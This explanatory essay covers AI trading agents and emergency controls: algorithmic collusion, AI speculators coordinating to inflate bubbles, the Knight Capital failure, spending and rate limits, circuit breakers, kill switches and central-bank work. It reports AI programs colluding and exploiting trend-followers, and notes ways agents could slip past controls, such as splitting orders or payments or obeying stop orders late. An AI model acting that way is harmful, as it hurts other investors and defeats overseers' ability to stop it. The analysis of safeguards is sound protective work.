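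Goldstein (2026) gives two explanations for how trading programs collude, depending on how much random trading there is. When there is little, the programs treat an unusual price move as a sign that somebody has traded too much, and they punish it. When there is a lot, they abandon aggressive strategies too readily after bad luck, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Other investors lose in both cases, because trading becomes harder and prices carry less information.

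*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later paper from the same group, lets the speculators plan. It describes a market where some investors are trend-followers, who buy because the price has risen. Suppose an asset is worth 100 and the speculators buy together at an average of 102. The trend-followers then push the price to 120, and the speculators sell to them at an average of 112. The speculators gain 10 a share, and the trend-followers lose when the price returns to 100.

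Coordinating to inflate a bubble is harder to sustain than an ordinary cartel, because the larger the bubble, the more each speculator gains by selling before the others. Punishment is also weak, because if someone defects early, no large bubble forms and there is little profit to withhold. In simulations, programs with a planning module still learned to coordinate when trend-following was strong, and they made the market much more fragile.

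De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1990 that rational speculators can gain by encouraging trend-followers. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents that trade with a pool whose prices follow a formula. It also concludes that a regulator needs a statistic that tracks prices over time. Nobody has yet shown that AI speculators gain by encouraging trend-followers in a real market.

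### When speed favours buyers

Faster pricing helps buyers if a seller can win business with a price cut before rivals respond. In the first example, the market has a 2% risk of ending each day, so it lasts another 50 days on average. A price war costs each seller about £60 a day, or £3,000 over that time. If the rival responds within an hour, undercutting it gains only about £4. Faster shoppers wouldn't change this, because the £4 already assumes that every customer switches at once.

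Large orders could make it profitable to undercut a rival, even one that responds within a second. Suppose a hospital asks both sellers for one sealed offer on an order worth several weeks of the whole market's usual sales. A seller that wins the order instead of sharing it gains £100 for each day of usual sales the order is worth. If the order is worth more than 30 days' sales, the gain exceeds the cost of the price war. Shopping agents might therefore lower prices more by combining their users' purchases and asking for sealed offers than by checking public prices every second.

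## How can people limit damage that happens faster than they can react?

A program that sets a bad price usually costs its owner some sales before somebody corrects it. When a fault is faster or larger, it can do serious damage before anyone responds. That damage is roughly

damage = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a faulty agent loses £1,000 a minute. If a person takes 10 minutes to notice, 4 to decide what to do and 1 to do it, the fault costs £15,000. An instant off switch would save only £1,000 of that. If the owner can afford to lose only £3,000 and people still need 15 minutes, a control has to keep the agent from losing more than £200 a minute. People can set this control in advance, and it then works at the agent's speed.

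### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the loss to a single server.

Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight had abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, that setting started the old function again. The function used to stop when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and hadn't retested the rest, so the function now sent orders indefinitely.

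In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. The fault cost an average of about $10 million a minute.

| Time until the orders stop | Loss at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | $460 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
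| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 1 second | $170,000 |

These are only averages, because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of its positions.

Knight could have noticed the fault before it lost any money. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. But Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the open, senior staff saw a large position growing in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, and it didn't display the limits they were supposed to enforce.

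Knight also took time to decide what to do, because it had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function there too. If all eight servers handled similar numbers of these orders, losses could then have grown eight times as fast.

The account where the position built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the orders within about a second. If Knight had lost the same share of a $2 million position, the loss would have been about $140,000. American rules already required such limits, and Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied.

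### Limits on size, spending and speed

A limit on order size blocks any oversized order and takes almost no time to check, but an agent can pass it by placing many small orders. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so a size limit would probably have let them through.

A limit on total spending or exposure stops an agent when its actions add up to too much, but it fails if the total is out of date or incomplete. Suppose an agent with a £1,000 budget has spent £900 and has ten offers of £100 outstanding. If sellers accept all ten, it will have spent £1,900. The limit therefore has to count outstanding offers as well as purchases, which Knight's position limits didn't do. Even if each agent's limit works, an operator that runs 500 copies with £1,000 each has put £500,000 at risk, and a shared fault could lose all of it.

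A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time and delays or rejects the rest. It gives people time to respond but doesn't cap the damage by itself, since an agent limited to ten orders a minute can still send 14,400 in a day. It can also block messages that would reduce harm. A market maker that has used up its allowance can't cancel its stale quotes, so a sensible rate limit exempts cancellations.

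Any of these limits can have gaps. Knight's program blocked trades at prices more than 9.5% from the best quote, but the check didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders had arrived by then. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data to set real prices. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

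### When a pause helps

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit. American stock exchanges use two kinds. If the price of a single share stays at the edge of an allowed range for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

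A pause helps when buyers exist but need time to arrive. During the 2010 crash, a five-second halt was enough for the futures price to steady. Longer halts have a more mixed record. In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, triggering a pause each time. It never reached the next threshold of 13%, but it closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, so on three of the four days it ended below the level that triggered the pause. These figures don't show how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

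The prospect of a halt can also cause selling. Suppose selling now costs a trader 1% compared with waiting, but a trader who waits loses 5% if a halt comes first. Selling now is better on average if the chance of a halt is above 20%. Each early sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt, which gives the next trader more reason to sell early.

China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 that seems to have had this effect. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall stopped it for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, then reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. Frightened investors might have sold anyway, but the rule gave them another reason to, because the second limit was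 close to the first and would prevent them from selling until the next day. Traders have much less reason to rush when a halt lasts only five seconds.

### Many separate halts on 24 August 2015

Pausing trading in each share separately can make other prices harder to work out. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, many American shares opened late or far below their previous prices. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Most involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves.

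A market maker estimates what such a fund is worth by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. If a fifth of the fund is in shares with no current price, and each might have lost up to 20% of its value, the fund could be worth up to 4% less than it seems. A cautious market maker lowers its bid by at least that much, or stops bidding. The fund's price then falls and may reach the limit that pauses trading in the fund as well.

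One large fund that follows the S&P 500 briefly fell by about 26%, while the index fell by little more than 5%. The index was partly out of date because some of its shares hadn't yet traded. Pausing all shares and funds together would have kept their prices more consistent, but it would have stopped trading in shares that had no problem.

A circuit breaker triggered by price can miss a fault altogether. Knight spread its trades over 154 stocks, and a breaker that monitors each stock separately may detect only modest price moves while one firm builds up an enormous position.

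### Kill switches

A kill switch lets an operator or an authority shut off one agent or all the agents in a market. A person usually has to decide to use it, and that decision can be the slowest step. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, suggests in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) that the decision may be hard with neural networks, because a tiny change in prices could flip a network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A person would find it extremely difficult to know whether the network had made an error or had found something real.

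Operators can make the decision to pause easier by comparing the costs beforehand. Suppose a pause costs £10,000 and a real fault would cost £500,000 while staff investigated. Pausing first is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a fault is above 2%. Staff who have agreed to this rule in advance can pause without being sure that something is wrong.

Hall concludes that trading algorithms need both internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch. Hall thinks it is less dangerous to use neural networks to find trading signals and simpler, more predictable programs to trade on them. That would also make a fault easier to recognise.

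An operator may not stop damage that a group of agents is causing by shutting off its own agent. If ten similar agents are selling, shutting off one leaves nine still selling. In a feedback loop, the effect of removing an agent depends on how much it contributes. Stopping either program ends a loop between two booksellers, but larger groups can keep a loop going. Suppose ten equal agents together have a loop gain of 1.2, so each change grows by a fifth per round. Removing one agent lowers the gain to 1.08, and the change keeps growing. Removing two lowers it to 0.96, and the change dies out. An operator that controls only one of the ten can't stop the growth alone, and if it shuts off its agent first, it may leave the profit to its rivals.

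Shutting off every AI agent can also do harm, because some of them are buyers. The table shows a market in balance before the shutdown.

| | Shares offered per minute | Shares wanted per minute |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |
| After stopping all AI agents | 50 | 30 |

Sellers now outnumber buyers, and the price falls further. The trading firms that switched off their systems in May 2010 had a similar effect. A circuit breaker that halts the whole market avoids this imbalance because it stops buyers and sellers at once.

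A switch also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its orders stopped. An operator therefore needs a plan for cancelling the agent's outstanding orders and closing its positions without causing another disturbance.

### Keeping irreversible decisions for people

People can't approve every action of a fast agent, but they may be able to approve the few that nobody can reverse. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and only two are irreversible, one reviewer has half an hour for each. Certain kinds of action, such as deleting the only copy of a database or launching a weapon, always require approval, so the control doesn't depend on anyone noticing that something has gone wrong.

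This control fails if the agent can reach the same result through actions that look harmless. A thousand payments of £10 can take as much from an account as one payment of £10,000. It also works only when the agent has time to wait, so it doesn't suit contests decided by speed.

Sometimes an operator can make an action reversible. A bank could hold a large payment for an hour before releasing it, so the customer has time to cancel. The agent can continue other work meanwhile, and a reviewer needs to check only the payments that somebody questions.

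### What the Bank of England is considering

In June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden posed this as a question for simulations to explore, and did not propose a trigger or say who would use the switch. The same simulations could explore whether agents' goals might include public policy objectives. In September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, went further and called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

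Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity, the ready supply of people willing to trade, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). No single emergency stop would deal with all three problems. A circuit breaker can interrupt a sudden price move, but colluding agents may keep prices steady and never trigger it. A switch that removes AI agents would reduce liquidity further if those agents had become the main market makers.

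Business Quarter reports that in its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee also said widespread use of agents could speed up movements of bank deposits and investments, even if every agent works as its owner intended. Suppose a bank has £10 billion in cash and customers withdraw £200 million an hour. The bank has 50 hours to find more cash. If agents withdraw money twenty times as fast, it has two and a half hours. The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence.

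People can also prepare to recover after controls have failed. Breeden asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian scheme launched in 2022, and whether key firms should be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch. These measures could reduce the damage that continues after a fault is stopped, but they wouldn't stop it sooner.

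### Project Logos

The Bank is gathering evidence through Project Logos, the simulated market of AI portfolio managers that it runs with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), researchers will compare the LLM agents' choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. One concern is that many firms may use the same models.

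The BIS's *Project Logos* poster adds two aims relevant to emergency controls, which are to examine whether the agents amplify shocks when the market is under stress and to explore interventions that could change the agents' behaviour. The researchers plan to produce a working prototype and a report. The project was still under way when BIS updated its page in June 2026, and the page gave no results.

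The simulation could test whether a warning, a limit or a change of instructions makes agents less likely to sell together. It is less suited to testing a stop that must work within milliseconds, because it models how managers divide money among investments over time. A market-wide kill switch would need a separate test with realistic delays and some agents that fail to stop.

### AI agents outside exchanges

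AI agents that shop, book travel or rent computing power across the internet have no single operator that knows them all, puts their orders in sequence and can halt them all at once, as an exchange does for its members. Limits are the easiest tool there, because each owner can set a budget and each website can restrict how often an agent contacts it. But if a website allows £1,000 of orders per account and one agent can open ten accounts, that agent can place £10,000 of orders.

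Identifying agents is therefore a central problem. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, which customer it represented and what that customer had authorised it to do. Some institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. This protects the accounts but can split the market into closed systems. Breeden wants authorities to prevent such a split as AI firms and payment companies develop their own rules for agents.

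*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared tools that could replace some of what an exchange provides. An identifier would link an agent to the person or company responsible for it. Separate channels for agents would let a service block agents while people kept using it. Services could also add ways to reverse an agent's actions. These tools would work only if services adopted them widely and refused agents that avoided them, since a faulty or hostile agent could otherwise switch to a service that didn't require them.

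AI suppliers could act as central operators for the agents that use their models. In the Bank's October survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to 凤凰网, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. A supplier could stop thousands of agents at once, including healthy ones and those buying from everyone else. A faulty update could also spread through the same connection. Only 24% of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about security, so many firms might not know which of their agents a supplier's shutdown would affect.

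Without a common clock, a stop order also reaches agents at different times. An agent that obeys at once leaves the resource to any rival that obeys ten seconds later, so each operator has a reason to be slow. One remedy is to give agents permission that expires unless somebody renews it. If permission lasts 60 seconds, every agent that respects the rule stops within a minute of its last renewal, even if no stop order reaches it. But a failure in the renewal system would stop healthy agents too. When the system recovered, they might all try to renew at once, as Amazon's servers did in October 2025, so it would need to readmit them gradually.
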